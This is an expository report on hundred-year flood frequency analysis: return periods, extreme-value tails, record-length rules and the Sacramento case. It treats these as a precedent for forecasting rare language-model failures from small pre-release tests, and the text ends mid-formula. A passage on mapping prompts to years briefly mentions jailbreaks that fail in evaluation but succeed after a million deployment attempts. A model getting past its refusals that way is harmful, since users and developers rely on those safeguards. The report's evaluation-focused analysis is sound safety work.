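# Hundred-year flood estimation from short records as a precedent for forecasting rare AI model failures

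## What a hundred-year flood is, and what its counterpart is for a language model

A hundred-year flood is a flood that a river has a 1% chance of reaching or exceeding at a given place in any one year. Hydrologists measure its size as discharge, the volume of water that passes a gauge each second, and call the 1% the annual exceedance probability. The return period, written T, is one divided by that probability, and it is the average number of years between floods of at least that size. The discharge for a given return period is called its return level, so a river's hundred-year flood is a number in cubic metres or cubic feet per second. The same river also has a five-hundred-year flood, which is larger and has an annual exceedance probability of 0.2%.

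The US government chose the 1% flood in the 1960s as the basis for the National Flood Insurance Program. Holmes and Dinicola (2010), in *100-Year flood*, a handout from the U.S. Geological Survey (USGS), describe the choice as a balance between protecting the public and avoiding overly strict regulation. Gauge records usually cover 20 to 60 years, but engineers want estimates for floods with return periods of 100 to 500 years, according to the Hydrologic Frequency Analysis Work Group's *Bulletin 17-B Guidelines for Determining Flood Flow Frequency Frequently Asked Questions* (2005), a guide from a US advisory body. Hydrologists therefore fit a curve to the measured floods and extend it to estimate larger, rarer ones.

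Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have to make the same kind of estimate. They test a model on hundreds or thousands of prompts before release, but it then answers billions of queries a day (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*). A failure that occurs once in ten million queries will almost certainly be absent from the test, but at a billion queries a day it will occur about a hundred times on the first day.

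### One per cent a year

The Hydrologic Frequency Analysis Work Group's guide treats each year as an independent draw, so a hundred-year flood has a 1% chance of occurring in any year, no matter when the last one happened. The guide describes a homeowner who had just repaired a flooded house, and whose friend wrongly assured him that further improvements were safe because the next such flood was 99 years off. If a levee (a flood embankment) has a 1% chance of overtopping in any year, the chance for next year is 1 in 100 whether the river went over it last year or has stayed below it for 99 years. The chance that it overtops in both of the next two years is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, but once the first overtopping has happened, the chance of another the following year is still 1 in 100.

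The gaps between floods of a given size vary widely around their average. On the Embarras River in Illinois, Holmes and Dinicola put the ten-year flood at about 31,100 cubic feet per second. Over 98 years, the gaps between floods of that size ranged from 4 to 28 years, with an average close to ten. The USGS now prefers the term "1-percent annual exceedance probability flood" for the hundred-year flood, because it doesn't suggest that a century will pass between such floods.

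The chance of at least one T-year flood in n years follows from the chance of none. A single year passes without one with probability 1 − 1/T. If the years are independent, and the river does not change, n years in a row pass without one with probability (1 − 1/T)^n. The chance of one or more is what remains:

P(at least one in n years) = 1 − (1 − 1/T)^n

The chance of at least one hundred-year flood during a 30-year mortgage is 1 − 0.99^30, or 26%. Over a hundred years it is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%, so more than a third of centuries contain no hundred-year flood. For any long return period, the chance of at least one event within that period is about 63%.

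A 30-year period has a 26% chance of containing a hundred-year flood, so about three out of four 30-year records contain none, and the hydrologist has to estimate the size of a flood larger than any in the record. The chance of two or more hundred-year floods within ten years is about 0.4% at any one gauge, but the USGS ran more than 7,500 gauges in 2010, so about 32 of them would be expected to record two or more in any given decade by chance alone. This calculation is ours, but the Work Group offers the same reassurance to a town that has had two such floods in ten years, explaining that with thousands of streams, it was bound to happen somewhere.

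### Two ways to turn a river into data

A gauge produces a continuous trace of the water level, which a hydrologist has to reduce to a list of floods before fitting anything.

Flood estimates usually use annual maxima, the highest peak of each year, so thirty years of record give thirty numbers. This discards some floods. Another correspondent in the Work Group's guide was shocked that engineers had counted only one of the two floods that struck his town in the same year, at Easter and around Labor Day. The reply is that an annual exceedance probability is the probability of one or more exceedances in a year, and the largest peak shows whether there was one. Little is lost for levees and floodplain maps, where the floods of interest are rare and a second one in the same year would mostly damage what the first had already wrecked. Annual maxima are not enough for a low road crossing that floods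 several times a year, because the number of floods matters there.

The alternative to using annual maxima is to keep every peak above a chosen threshold. Statisticians call this method peaks over threshold, and American hydrologists speak of a partial-duration series. Each observation above the threshold is an exceedance. A wet year may contribute four and a dry year none, so the method can use more of the large floods in the same record. It also requires two decisions that annual maxima avoid. The hydrologist must decide when two nearby peaks belong to the same storm, since the mathematics assumes independent events, and must also choose the threshold. It has to be low enough to leave a usable number of floods, because an estimate based on a handful of values varies widely from sample to sample, but high enough that ordinary high water doesn't shape the curve for extreme floods.

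At long return periods, the two ways of counting give nearly the same result. If peaks above some level occur at random, on average once per hundred years, the chance of at least one in a given year is 0.995%, which is close to 1%.

### The shape of the tail

Maxima and exceedances each have their own family of curves, and the justification for both resembles the central limit theorem. Under mild conditions, averages of many independent quantities tend towards a bell curve, whatever the quantities are. Maxima and exceedances also tend towards limiting forms. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026) explains these forms for readers in machine learning.

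For maxima over long blocks, such as years, the limit is the generalized extreme value distribution. The probability that the annual maximum stays at or below x is

G(x) = exp{ −[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ) }

where μ sets the location of the curve, σ > 0 its spread, and ξ is the shape parameter. (Engelke and colleagues write γ for ξ, and some hydrology texts reverse its sign.) Setting G(x) equal to 1 − 1/T and solving for x gives the return level:

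x_T = μ + (σ/ξ){ [−ln(1 − 1/T)]^(−ξ) − 1 }

For exceedances of a high threshold u, the limit is the generalized Pareto distribution. Given that a peak has passed u, the probability that it passes u by more than y is

P(X − u > y | X > u) = [1 + ξy/σ]^(−1/ξ)

If peaks pass u on average λ times a year, the return level is

x_T = u + (σ/ξ)[ (λT)^ξ − 1 ]

The scale σ differs between the two families, but ξ is the same in both because both describe the same tail. American federal practice uses neither family. USGS's *Guidelines for determining flood flow frequency* (2018), known as Bulletin 17C, fits a log-Pearson Type III curve to annual peaks. That curve has a parameter for its asymmetry, which is as hard to estimate from a short record as ξ is.

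The shape parameter ξ governs how fast floods grow as they get rarer. When ξ is zero, the generalized extreme value distribution becomes the Gumbel distribution, G(x) = exp{−exp[−(x − μ)/σ]}. Its tail decays exponentially, so every tenfold increase in the return period adds the same amount to the size of the flood. When ξ is positive, the tail is heavy and each tenfold increase adds more than the one before. When ξ is negative, each adds less, and flood sizes approach an upper limit.

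An invented river makes this concrete. Suppose its flood peaks pass 1,000 cubic metres per second once a year on average, and that σ is 200. The generalized Pareto formula gives these return levels, in cubic metres per second:

| Shape parameter ξ | 10-year flood | 100-year flood | 1,000-year flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 1,369 | 1,602 | 1,749 |
| 0 | 1,461 | 1,921 | 2,382 |
| 0.2 | 1,585 | 2,512 | 3,981 |

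With ξ at zero, each step to the right adds about 460. The steps grow from 927 to 1,469 when ξ is 0.2 and shrink when it is −0.2, where no flood can exceed 2,000. The three ten-year floods are within 16% of each other, a difference that is easy to miss in a few decades of erratic floods, but the highest thousand-year figure is more than double the lowest.

The disagreement looks worse for a levee that has already been built. Suppose it can hold back a flow of up to 1,921 cubic metres per second, the hundred-year flood for ξ = 0. The river would overtop it about once in 26 years if the true shape parameter is 0.2, but less than once in 300,000 years if it is −0.2. An error in ξ distorts the estimate more the further the curve extends beyond the data, and for language models it has to extend very far.

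### Prompts for years

This report's comparison of rivers with language models does not come from either field's manuals, although Jones and colleagues do borrow extreme value theory for their forecasts. In this comparison, a sampled prompt corresponds to a year.

| River | Language model |
|---|---|
| One year of record | One sampled prompt |
| Record length N, in years | Number of sampled prompts |
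| Peak discharge | Severity score of the response |
| Height of the levee | Score above which a response counts as a failure |
| Flood that overtops the levee | Failure |
| Annual exceedance probability | Probability of failure per query |
| Return period, in years | Average number of queries between failures |

The same formula applies to n queries as to n years. If a model fails on average once in a million queries, a test of 3,000 prompts has a 0.3% chance of catching a failure. A million queries have a 63% chance of producing at least one, and a billion will produce about a thousand. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, which summarizes the work by Jones and colleagues for general readers, gives the example of a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's refusals. The jailbreak looks useless after thousands of attempts in an evaluation, then works after a million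 in deployment.

The analogy is weakest for the severity score. A river that stays below its levee for thirty years still leaves thirty measured peaks, from which an engineer can tell whether the water came within one metre of the top or only within five. In many tests of language models, a grader marks each response only as harmful or harmless. Three thousand harmless marks look identical whether or not the model came near to failing, and they contain no exceedances to which a tail could be fitted. Before applying any method from hydrology, the developer has to find a quantity that varies below the point of failure. Jones and colleagues use the elicitation probability, the chance that a response sampled from one fixed prompt shows the behaviour in question.

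A grader can also score responses from 0 to 10, but such a score is less informative than a discharge measurement. Another 500 cubic metres per second is the same amount of water at any stage of a flood, whereas the step from 6 to 7 on a grader's scale need not equal the step from 8 to 9. The scale also has a maximum, which puts an upper limit on the tail regardless of the model. The shape parameter, ξ, also depends on the scale of measurement. For example, taking logarithms of a quantity with a heavy tail gives one whose tail decays exponentially, with ξ equal to zero. When everyone measures discharge in cubic metres per second, a river's ξ describes the river, but the ξ of a severity score depends partly on how the score was designed.

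A language model has no natural equivalent of a year. Floods follow seasons, so the year is a natural period over which to take a maximum. Each annual maximum also summarizes twelve months of flow, whereas a prompt is a single draw. A developer could group prompts into batches of a thousand and keep the worst response from each, but the batch size would be arbitrary, so peaks over threshold suits prompts better.

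Both the flood estimate and the model forecast also depend on the future resembling the sample. For a river, this means that future floods follow the same distribution as those on record, a property called stationarity. For a model, test prompts must come from the same distribution as real users' queries. Jones and colleagues make this assumption in their method, and they name a mismatch between evaluation and deployment as a reason testing can miss failures, separate from the difference in scale.

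### How far the curve has to reach

The extrapolation ratio, defined here as the target return period divided by the record length, shows the difference in scale most clearly. A hundred-year flood estimated from 30 years of record has a ratio of about 3. According to the USGS online explainer *Floods*, ten years is the shortest record from which hydrologists will compute return periods, and a hundred-year estimate from ten years has a ratio of 10. The most demanding case in the Work Group's ordinary range, a five-hundred-year flood estimated from 20 years, has a ratio of 25.

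Suppose a developer has 3,000 prompts and wants to know about a failure that occurs once in a billion queries. A billion is about 330,000 times the number of prompts. At the same ratio, a hydrologist with a 30-year river record would be estimating the ten-million-year flood. The ratio for a hundred-year flood is only about 3, and the developer would need about 300 million prompts to match it.

Hydrologists are wary at ratios far below that. The Work Group's guide describes a trailer-park owner who downloaded the data after a terrible flood, ran the federal method, and concluded that it was a 5,320-year flood and that his land lay above the 6,000-year level. The flood agency would say only that the flood was more than twice as big as the hundred-year flood and that the park lay outside the hundred-year floodplain. The Work Group sides with the agency. It advises avoiding extrapolation where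 possible, going no further than necessary, looking for independent evidence, and not putting much trust in the result. It accepts curves out to 500 years because design standards require them, "even if not necessarily accurate or reliable". Where a long extrapolation is unavoidable because failure would be catastrophic, it suggests considering a different design that would fail less badly.

Even the ordinary hundred-year estimate is rough. For the Big Piney River in Missouri, Holmes and Dinicola estimate the hundred-year flood at 44,300 cubic feet per second, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,600 to 56,400. That interval corresponds to a difference of a little over two feet in water level, which can determine whether a building's ground floor floods.

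### What a clean record proves by itself

Some statements about rare events need no curve. Suppose m independent trials produce no failure, and let p be the unknown probability of failure in each. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^m. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the largest failure rate that remains reasonably compatible with the record. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the answer is very nearly

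p = 3/m

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/m, fewer than one in twenty series of m trials would have no failures. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Hanley, a Canadian statistician, published it in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to their fellow surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), for series of more than 30 cases. Some surgeons were claiming zero mortality for new keyhole operations after series in which nobody had died.

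By this rule, thirty years without an overtopping put an upper limit of about 10% on a levee's yearly chance of being overtopped, so the record alone cannot rule out a levee that fails once a decade. Showing this way that a levee withstands the hundred-year flood would take about 300 years without an overtopping. For a model, 3,000 prompts without a failure give an upper limit of 0.1%, or one query in a thousand, which allows up to a million failures over a billion queries. A developer would need three billion prompts without a failure to lower the limit to one in a billion.

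The rule uses only the count of failures, so it works as well for a yes-or-no test as for a severity score. It still needs independent trials drawn from the same distribution as deployment, and 3,000 variations on a few dozen prompts would not count as 3,000 trials. The rule cannot support extrapolation beyond the record. After m trials without a failure, it supports a claimed return period of about m/3 trials, an extrapolation ratio of one third. The hydrologist's ratio of 3 is about ten times as large, and the developer's is about a million times as large, so both need an assumption about the shape of the tail.

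## How long a record a hundred-year estimate needs

A hydrologist who has chosen the right family of curves can still get the hundred-year flood badly wrong, because a short record may by chance contain too many large floods or too few. The largest flood in a 25-year record has a 5% chance of being smaller than the river's true nine-year flood and a 5% chance of being larger than the true 490-year flood. We calculated these figures from the formula (1 − 1/T)^n, and they hold for any river where floods are independent from year to year. The hydrologist has only one such flood and cannot tell from the record where in that range it lies.

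### An artificial river

Manuel Benson, an engineer at the USGS, measured the effect of this luck in 1952 by using invented flood data whose true frequency curve he knew. He made up 1,000 annual peaks that fell exactly on a straight line when plotted on extreme-value graph paper, which means that they followed a Gumbel distribution. He then drew peaks at random to form records of 10, 25, 50 and 100 years, and compared their frequency curves with the line. He also extended the curves past the end of their records, guided by their lower parts, to see how far such extensions could be trusted. *Flood-frequency analyses, Manual of Hydrology* (Dalrymple, 1960) printed the full study, and Benson described it in *Evolution of Methods for Evaluating the Occurrence of Floods* (1962).

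The short records differed widely, and even the 100-year records varied more than Benson expected. He pointed out that a real gauge with 25 years of data could, by chance alone, have produced any of the curves from his 25-year samples. He needed 12 years of record to estimate the mean annual flood within 25%, 95% of the time.

The mean annual flood has a return period of 2.33 years, so almost any record contains several floods of that size. According to the Hydrologic Frequency Analysis Work Group, chance error is smallest near the two-year flood and increases for rarer ones. Benson's river was also easier to estimate floods for than a real one, because it had no measurement errors, no change in climate or land use, and floods that all came from one known distribution. He cautioned that his numbers depended on these assumptions.

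Bulletin 17B, a federal guide that the USGS published in 1982 and has since replaced with Bulletin 17C, contains a formula for confidence limits on the hundred-year flood. Its worked example is a river with 50 years of record and an estimated hundred-year flood of 4,150 cubic feet per second. Limits calculated this way have a 90% chance of enclosing the true value. In the table, only the record length changes. The 50-year row comes from the Bulletin, and we calculated the others with its formula.

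| Record length | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2,580 | 11,040 |
| 25 years | 3,010 | 6,790 |
| 50 years | 3,270 | 5,700 |
| 100 years | 3,490 | 5,140 |

With ten years of data, the upper limit is more than four times the lower one. Both limits come within 25% of the estimate after about 93 years, and within 10% after about 440 years. Few gauges have 93 years of data, and none has 440. A river whose floods vary less from year to year would need a shorter record. However, the formula treats the asymmetry of the curve as known, and a hydrologist with a short record has to estimate that too, which adds uncertainty.

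The required length rises so steeply because chance errors shrink roughly with the square root of the number of years. Halving the error takes a record about four times as long, so a gauge with 25 years of data would need about 75 more to halve its error.

### Resampling real records

Hu, Nikolopoulos and colleagues (2020), in *Sensitivity of flood frequency analysis to data record, statistical model, and parameter estimation methods*, ran a similar experiment on real rivers. They selected 299 US gauges with at least 70 years of annual peaks, keeping only rivers mostly undisturbed by dams, towns and other human changes and rejecting any record with a statistically significant trend. From each gauge's peaks they drew artificial records of 10 to 50 years with replacement, so the same flood could appear more than once. They repeated the draw 10,000 times and estimated the 5-, 10-, 50- and 100-year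 floods each time.

Hu and colleagues used estimates from 70-year records as their reference. They measured bias by comparing the median of the short-record estimates with the reference, and uncertainty by the interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of the estimates. The medians came close to the reference once records reached about 35 years, but the spread took longer to stabilize. For the hundred-year flood, it was about 50% larger with 35 years of records than with 70, and about 100% larger with 20 years.

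These results are close to the square-root rule, which predicts a spread 41% larger with 35 years and 87% larger with 20 (our calculation). Most of the loss of precision from a short record is therefore ordinary sampling error, and a little more comes from fitting several parameters to few data. Hu and colleagues also found that the climate and other characteristics of the river basins made little difference.

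The choice of method mattered more. The spread was widest when they fitted the generalized extreme value distribution by maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the observed floods most probable. The log-Pearson Type III curve used in the United States had similar bias and a smaller spread. They also tested whether peaks over threshold could make up for a short record, using 20 years of continuous data at 220 gauges, and found no significant advantage over annual maxima. Benson had given a reason to expect this. The extra peaks mostly fill in the lower part of the curve, where data are already plentiful.

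The reference in this experiment was also an estimate. A 70-year record has only about an even chance of containing a hundred-year flood, so at roughly half the gauges the reference was an extrapolation. Resampling also cannot produce a flood larger than any in the original 70 years. The experiment measures how much precision a hydrologist loses with 20 or 35 years of record instead of 70, but not how far the 70-year estimate is from the truth. Hu and colleagues also excluded rivers with trends or heavy human disturbance, where an old record is least reliable.

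Estimates of the hundred-year flood on the Broad River in Georgia have varied substantially with the length of the record and whether it covered wet or dry years. Feaster (2010), in *Importance of record length with respect to estimating the 1-percent chance flood*, gives this as a reason for the usual advice to recalculate flood statistics regularly, such as every ten years.

### Where the rules of thumb come from

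American guidance has long set the minimum record for a statistical flood estimate at ten years. This minimum is a judgement about when a poor estimate becomes better than no estimate. Bulletin 17B says ten years is enough to "warrant statistical analysis" but offers no calculation to support it, and the ten-year row of the table above suggests why no calculation would be persuasive.

For a hundred-year flood, the USGS's Bulletin 17B calls for three kinds of evidence when the record is shorter than 25 years: a statistical fit to the record, a comparison with similar rivers, and a flood estimate calculated from rainfall or snowmelt. With 25 to 50 years of record, the first two are enough, and beyond 50 years the statistical fit alone is enough. For anything rarer than the hundred-year flood, the Bulletin calls for all three regardless of record length.

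The Bulletin also gives a way to combine such evidence. If nobody has worked out how accurate a regional estimate is, the engineer may treat it as worth ten years of record. In the Bulletin's example, a regional formula estimates a certain flood at 1,000 cubic feet per second, and 15 years of measurements at the site put the same flood at 2,000. The engineer averages the logarithms, with weights of 10 and 15, and gets 1,520. If the two estimates are independent, the result is as accurate as one from 25 years of record. The weighting follows from statistical theory, but the ten years credited to the regional estimate are an assumption.

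The US Army Corps of Engineers extended this idea to sites with little or no data. *ETL 1110-2-537* (1997), a technical letter to its engineers, includes a table that assigns an equivalent record length to each kind of estimate. A model that relies only on textbook coefficients counts as 10 to 15 years of record. A model calibrated to several floods at a short-lived gauge in the same basin counts as 20 to 30 years. In a note to the table, the Corps tells engineers to apply judgement.

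Some agencies set a minimum record length for each return period. TxDOT's *Data Requirements for Statistical Analysis*, a page of the Texas highway department's design guidance, requires 8 years of record for a ten-year flood, 10 for a 25-year flood, 15 for a 50-year flood and 20 for a hundred-year flood, and attributes these figures to USGS practice. The permitted extrapolation ratio rises from 1.25 for the ten-year flood to 5 for the hundred-year flood. Rarer floods are harder to estimate, so a rule designed for equal accuracy would not allow a higher ratio for them. The figures look more like a concession to the records that highway engineers have. For planning the gauge network, Carter and Benson, in *Concepts for the Design of Streamflow Data Programs*, wanted 25 years of record at key points on principal streams.

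A stricter rule holds that a hydrologist should not estimate floods with return periods longer than about twice the record, so estimating a hundred-year flood requires about 50 years of data. Hu and colleagues trace the rule to a 1963 study by Benson, which Britain's Natural Environment Research Council applied in 1975. For ocean waves, the Corps' coastal engineering manual, *EM 1110-2-1100 (Part II)* (2002), similarly singles out extrapolation beyond two or three times the record length. British practice sets a higher standard for pooled data, with station-years totalling five times the return period.

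Besides chance error, another reason for such a limit is that estimates far beyond the record assume the fitted curve continues unchanged. In 1962, Benson complained that published reports estimated 100-year, 1,000-year and even 10,000-year floods from less than 50 years of record. He and his colleagues had plotted about 100 of the longest US records on several kinds of graph paper, each of which would show one theoretical distribution as a straight line. No distribution fitted the whole country, and the curves bent upwards in some regions and downwards in others. Benson concluded that every available curve was an empirical fit with no basis in the physics of floods. He also quoted another hydrologist, Thomas, who thought that beyond the recorded floods the most elaborate fitting was no more reliable than extending the curve by eye.

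The chance error and the doubt about the curve both grow steadily as the estimate moves away from the data, with no jump at a factor of two, so where to stop depends on how much error the user can accept. Experimental work supports the rule, but the factor of two is a convention.

Dam engineers have to extrapolate beyond twice the length of the record. The Bureau of Reclamation, a federal agency that builds and runs dams in the western United States, has to consider floods that could destroy a dam and drown the people below it. Its *Hydrologic Hazard Analysis* (2019) calls for flood curves that extend beyond an annual exceedance probability of 1 in 10,000 for high-hazard dams, although the record at a site is often only 50 to 100 years long. For a 1-in-10,000 flood, the extrapolation ratio is then 100 to 200.

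The Bureau of Reclamation limits extrapolation by the type of data as well as the length of the record. A gauge record alone supports the shortest extension. Engineers can extrapolate further by adding records from other rivers in the region, historical floods, and traces that ancient floods left in the landscape. In one of Reclamation's examples, combining these traces and historical floods with a gauge record allows engineers to estimate the curve down to about 1 in 1,000 a year. Beyond that point, the curve is an extrapolation from the fitted distribution, and Reclamation requires engineers to report its uncertainty alongside it. For a hundred-year gauge record, the added evidence therefore extends the estimate about tenfold, to the 1,000-year flood, and estimating the 10,000-year flood means extrapolating the fitted curve by another factor of ten.

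A limit of this kind still requires judgement, because no one has 10,000 years of measurements to check the result against, but it is based on evidence an outsider can inspect. If an engineer claims to know the 5,000-year flood from 60 years of records at one gauge, a reviewer can ask what other evidence supports the claim.

### Why floods pass the estimate too often

Short records have another effect even when the estimates are right on average. If many towns each estimate their own hundred-year flood from a short record and build a levee to that height, floods will overtop more than 1% of those levees in an average year.

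Because of the way the tail curves, an estimate that is too low adds more risk than an equally large error on the high side removes. For a normal distribution, the true 1% level lies 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. If one town sets its level half a standard deviation too low and another sets its level half a standard deviation too high, their yearly chances of a flood are 3.4% and 0.24%. The errors in height average to zero, but the average chance of a flood is 1.8% rather than 1%.

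Bulletin 17B defines the expected probability as the average of these true probabilities over all the samples of a given size that might have been drawn. For a normal variable, it can be calculated exactly. (Flood peaks are far from normal, but their logarithms are often close enough for the same calculation to serve as an approximation.) Take n independent observations with mean x̄ and standard deviation s, and set the estimated 1% level at

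L = x̄ + 2.326s

A new observation X exceeds this level if (X − x̄)/s is greater than 2.326. If σ is the true standard deviation, X varies around the true mean with variance σ², and the error in x̄ adds σ²/n, so the difference X − x̄ has variance σ²(1 + 1/n). Because s is only an estimate of σ, the ratio follows Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal, with n − 1 degrees of freedom once it is scaled by √(1 + 1/n). Therefore

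P(X > L) = P( t₍ₙ₋₁₎ > 2.326/√(1 + 1/n) )

The table gives the result for three record lengths. Its last column shows how many standard deviations above the mean the level would have to be for the average chance to equal 1%.

| Record length | Average chance of passing the nominal 1% level | Equivalent return period | Corrected level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2.7% | 37 years | x̄ + 2.96s |
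| 30 years | 1.5% | 68 years | x̄ + 2.50s |
| 100 years | 1.1% | 88 years | x̄ + 2.38s |

The expected-probability correction replaces 2.33 with the figure in the last column. Bulletin 17B reports that published corrections for the normal distribution are also approximately right for its log-Pearson Type III curves, and recommends them to engineers who want to make a correction.

Whether to make the correction is disputed, and the USGS called it "a policy decision" in the Bulletin and left it open. Engineers most often made the correction when estimating annual flood damage or setting design standards. The Bulletin uses the uncorrected curve to calculate confidence limits and the chance of a flood over a period of years.

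An insurer covering a thousand towns, each with a ten-year record, has good reason to want the correction. If every town built its levees to the uncorrected 1% level, about 27 would flood in an average year. With the correction, the average would be ten, as a 1% level implies.

A single town that has to pay for its levee might object to the correction, because its uncorrected estimate is about as likely to be too high as too low, and the correction raises it in either case. With ten observations, the corrected level is on average 2.88 true standard deviations above the mean, the height of the 500-year flood (our calculation). Most towns would build more than they needed so that the average across all of them came out right. The insurer wants the right number of floods across many places, while the town wants the best estimate of the flood at one place.

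The same choice arises in labelling the largest flood on record. Benson lists several formulas that hydrologists had used. The largest flood in a ten-year record is a ten-year flood by the simplest formula, about a 15-year flood by one based on the median, and a 20-year flood by another. The USGS preferred (n + 1) divided by the flood's rank, where n is the number of years on record, which makes it an 11-year flood. This formula uses the average exceedance probability, as the correction does, and can be derived without fitting a curve. If eleven years are independent and alike, each is equally likely to contain the largest flood, so next year's flood has a 1 in 11 chance of exceeding the previous ten. By the same argument, the next prompt has a 1 in 3,001 chance of producing a worse response than any in a test of 3,000 prompts.

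### One in a billion from 3,000 observations

The correction can also be calculated for a language model. If a severity score follows a normal distribution exactly, the level that one response in a billion will exceed is 6.00 standard deviations above the mean. If a developer estimates that level from 3,000 independent scores, putting 6.00 and n = 3,000 into the formula for Student's t gives an average chance of about 1.13 in a billion that a response will exceed the estimate. Responses would therefore exceed it only about an eighth more often than they should, and raising it to 6.02 standard deviations would correct the error.

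The extrapolation ratio here is about 330,000, compared with 10 for a hundred-year flood estimated from a ten-year record, yet the ten-year record has the larger error. Floods pass its estimated hundred-year level 2.7 times as often as they should. The error is smaller here because the normal distribution has only two parameters, and 3,000 observations determine both of them well. The typical error in the standard deviation is about 1.3%, which moves a level six standard deviations from the mean by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. A single test can be further off than the average. If its level is too low by one standard error, about 1.6 responses in a billion will pass it. Forecasting one-in-a-billion failures to within a factor of two would still be accurate enough for a developer.

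The result depends on knowing the distribution and using the whole sample. If the scores actually follow a Gumbel distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, a response will pass the 6.00 level about once in 3,900 queries, roughly 250,000 times as often as the normal curve implies. The developer would probably catch this mistake, because the Gumbel distribution is lopsided enough to notice in 3,000 scores. A departure from the normal curve that begins further out is harder to see. Benson quotes the statisticians Dixon and Massey, who warned that a simple transformation can often make data look normal near the middle, but that establishing normality in the tails might take thousands of observations. They were discussing ordinary extreme percentages, which are far less extreme than one in a billion.

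A developer who doubts that the scores follow a normal curve can fit a tail to the highest scores alone. But using the top 100 of the 3,000 reduces the effective sample to 100, and the developer must also estimate the shape parameter from those 100 scores. The small correction of an eighth therefore no longer applies.

Even a perfect fit to all 3,000 scores can miss a failure that has a separate cause. If one prompt in 10,000 triggers a different behaviour that always scores above the chosen level, a test of 3,000 prompts has a 74% chance of including none of them. In that case the scores would show no sign of the behaviour, and the true failure rate would be 100,000 times the estimate.

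## Sacramento: how one flood changed the hundred-year estimate

The American River flows from California's Sierra Nevada to Sacramento, where it joins the Sacramento River. In the late 1990s, flooding there threatened more than 400,000 people and $40 billion of property, according to the National Research Council's *Improving American River Flood Frequency Analyses* (1999). An expert committee wrote the study at the request of the US Army Corps of Engineers, which had just revised its flood estimates after two very large floods in eleven years. Local, state and federal agencies were disputing the revised estimates.

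The city's main protection is Folsom Dam, finished in 1956. Engineers set the reservoir's design flood in 1945, when the continuous record of the river's floods, which begins in 1905, covered about 40 years. The design flood averaged 146,000 cubic feet per second over three days, according to Auburn Dam Watch's *ARWP Design Floods*, a table that takes the figure from the dam's 1959 operating manual. The three-day average matters more than the peak at Folsom because a reservoir can absorb a short burst but fills up if the high flow continues. All flows below are three-day averages in cubic feet per second, adjusted to what the river would have carried without its reservoirs.

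In February 1986 the river averaged 166,000 over three days, 14% more than the design flood. The storm strained the flood control system, and later studies put Sacramento's protection "substantially below" the hundred-year standard for flood insurance, according to the Corps' *Supplemental Information Report*. *Identification and Evaluation of Alternatives*, part of a 1995 National Academies review, compares the space Folsom had with the space it needed. Folsom normally kept 400,000 acre-feet empty for winter floods (an acre-foot covers one acre to a depth of one foot). It would have needed 498,000 to hold the hundred-year flood to 115,000, the flow that the levees downstream were designed to carry. That figure doesn't count any help from reservoirs upstream.

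The Corps proposed a second dam upstream, at Auburn. In 1991 it rated a dam holding 545,000 acre-feet as protection against the 200-year flood. In 1994 it rated a dam of the same capacity as protection against the 270-year flood. The Corps had changed its method of calculation between the two ratings, and the National Academies warn that they are not strictly comparable.

A second great flood came in January 1997, at 164,250. The following year, the Corps published its first new flood curve for the river since 1986, with a hundred-year flood of 215,000. Sacramento's levees no longer met the hundred-year standard under that estimate. According to the National Research Council, the Federal Emergency Management Agency redrew its maps and enforced building restrictions across most of the city's flood-prone areas but waived the higher insurance rates. The council's committee estimated the hundred-year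 flood at 185,000. The design flood of 1945 is only about a 50-year flood on the committee's curve, and the floods of 1986 and 1997 are both roughly 70-year floods (our calculation).

### From annual floods to a curve

The Corps and the committee both fitted a log-Pearson Type III curve, the standard federal method. The hydrologist first takes the base-10 logarithm of each year's largest flood, which pulls the few enormous floods closer to the many moderate ones. The hydrologist then calculates the mean X̄, standard deviation S and skew G of the n logarithms X. The skew measures how lopsided the logarithms are.

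G = n Σ(X − X̄)³ / [(n − 1)(n − 2)S³]

A positive skew means that the logarithms stretch further above the mean than below it. A negative skew means the reverse. The flood Q for a chosen annual exceedance probability then follows from

log Q = X̄ + K·S

where K, the frequency factor, depends on that probability and on the skew. With zero skew the logarithms follow a normal distribution, and K for the 1% flood is the 2.326 used earlier for a normal variable. With a skew of −0.1 it is 2.253.

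The National Research Council estimated a mean of 4.3329, a standard deviation of 0.4149 and a skew of −0.1. The logarithm of the hundred-year flood is therefore 4.3329 + 2.253 × 0.4149 = 5.268, which gives 185,000.

Taking logarithms spreads out the smallest values, so one very dry year can distort the whole curve, including the part for the large floods that matter for levees. Federal guidance therefore includes a test for unusually low values, and the hydrologist drops those that fail it. No year on the American River failed. The committee also repeated its fit while ignoring the exact size of all floods below a cut-off. The curve barely changed as the committee raised the cut-off in steps to 35,000, well above the river's median annual flood.

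### The skew

The skew is the least reliable of the three numbers when the record is short, because its formula cubes each year's distance from the mean. The 1986 flood lies 2.1 standard deviations above the mean of the logarithms. Since 2.1 cubed is more than nine, that flood adds as much to the skew as nine floods one standard deviation above the mean. The skew estimate therefore depends heavily on the few most extreme years, which are the ones most subject to luck.

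When the logarithms are nearly symmetric, the standard error of the skew (its typical chance error) is roughly √(6/n). For the American River's 93 years of records, this gives 0.25, the figure the National Research Council uses. The river's estimated skew is −0.06. The error is four times that size, so the record is too short to show whether the true skew is positive or negative. Reducing the error to 0.1 would take about 600 years of records.

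The effect of an error on the flood estimate depends on how far the curve is extrapolated. Using the statistics of the 93-year record, we calculated how much the estimated flood rises if each number in turn is one standard error too high.

| Number that is too high | Hundred-year flood | Thousand-year flood |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | +11% | +11% |
| Standard deviation | +18% | +24% |
| Skew | +19% | +41% |

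An error in the skew adds about as much uncertainty to the estimate of the hundred-year flood as an error in the standard deviation does. For the thousand-year flood, the skew is by far the largest source of uncertainty.

Hydrologists reduce this error by averaging the gauge's own skew with one from the surrounding region. Bulletin 17B weights each skew by the inverse of its mean square error, which equals its error variance if the estimate is unbiased. Bulletin 17C keeps that principle.

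G_weighted = (V_regional × G_gauge + V_gauge × G_regional) / (V_regional + V_gauge)

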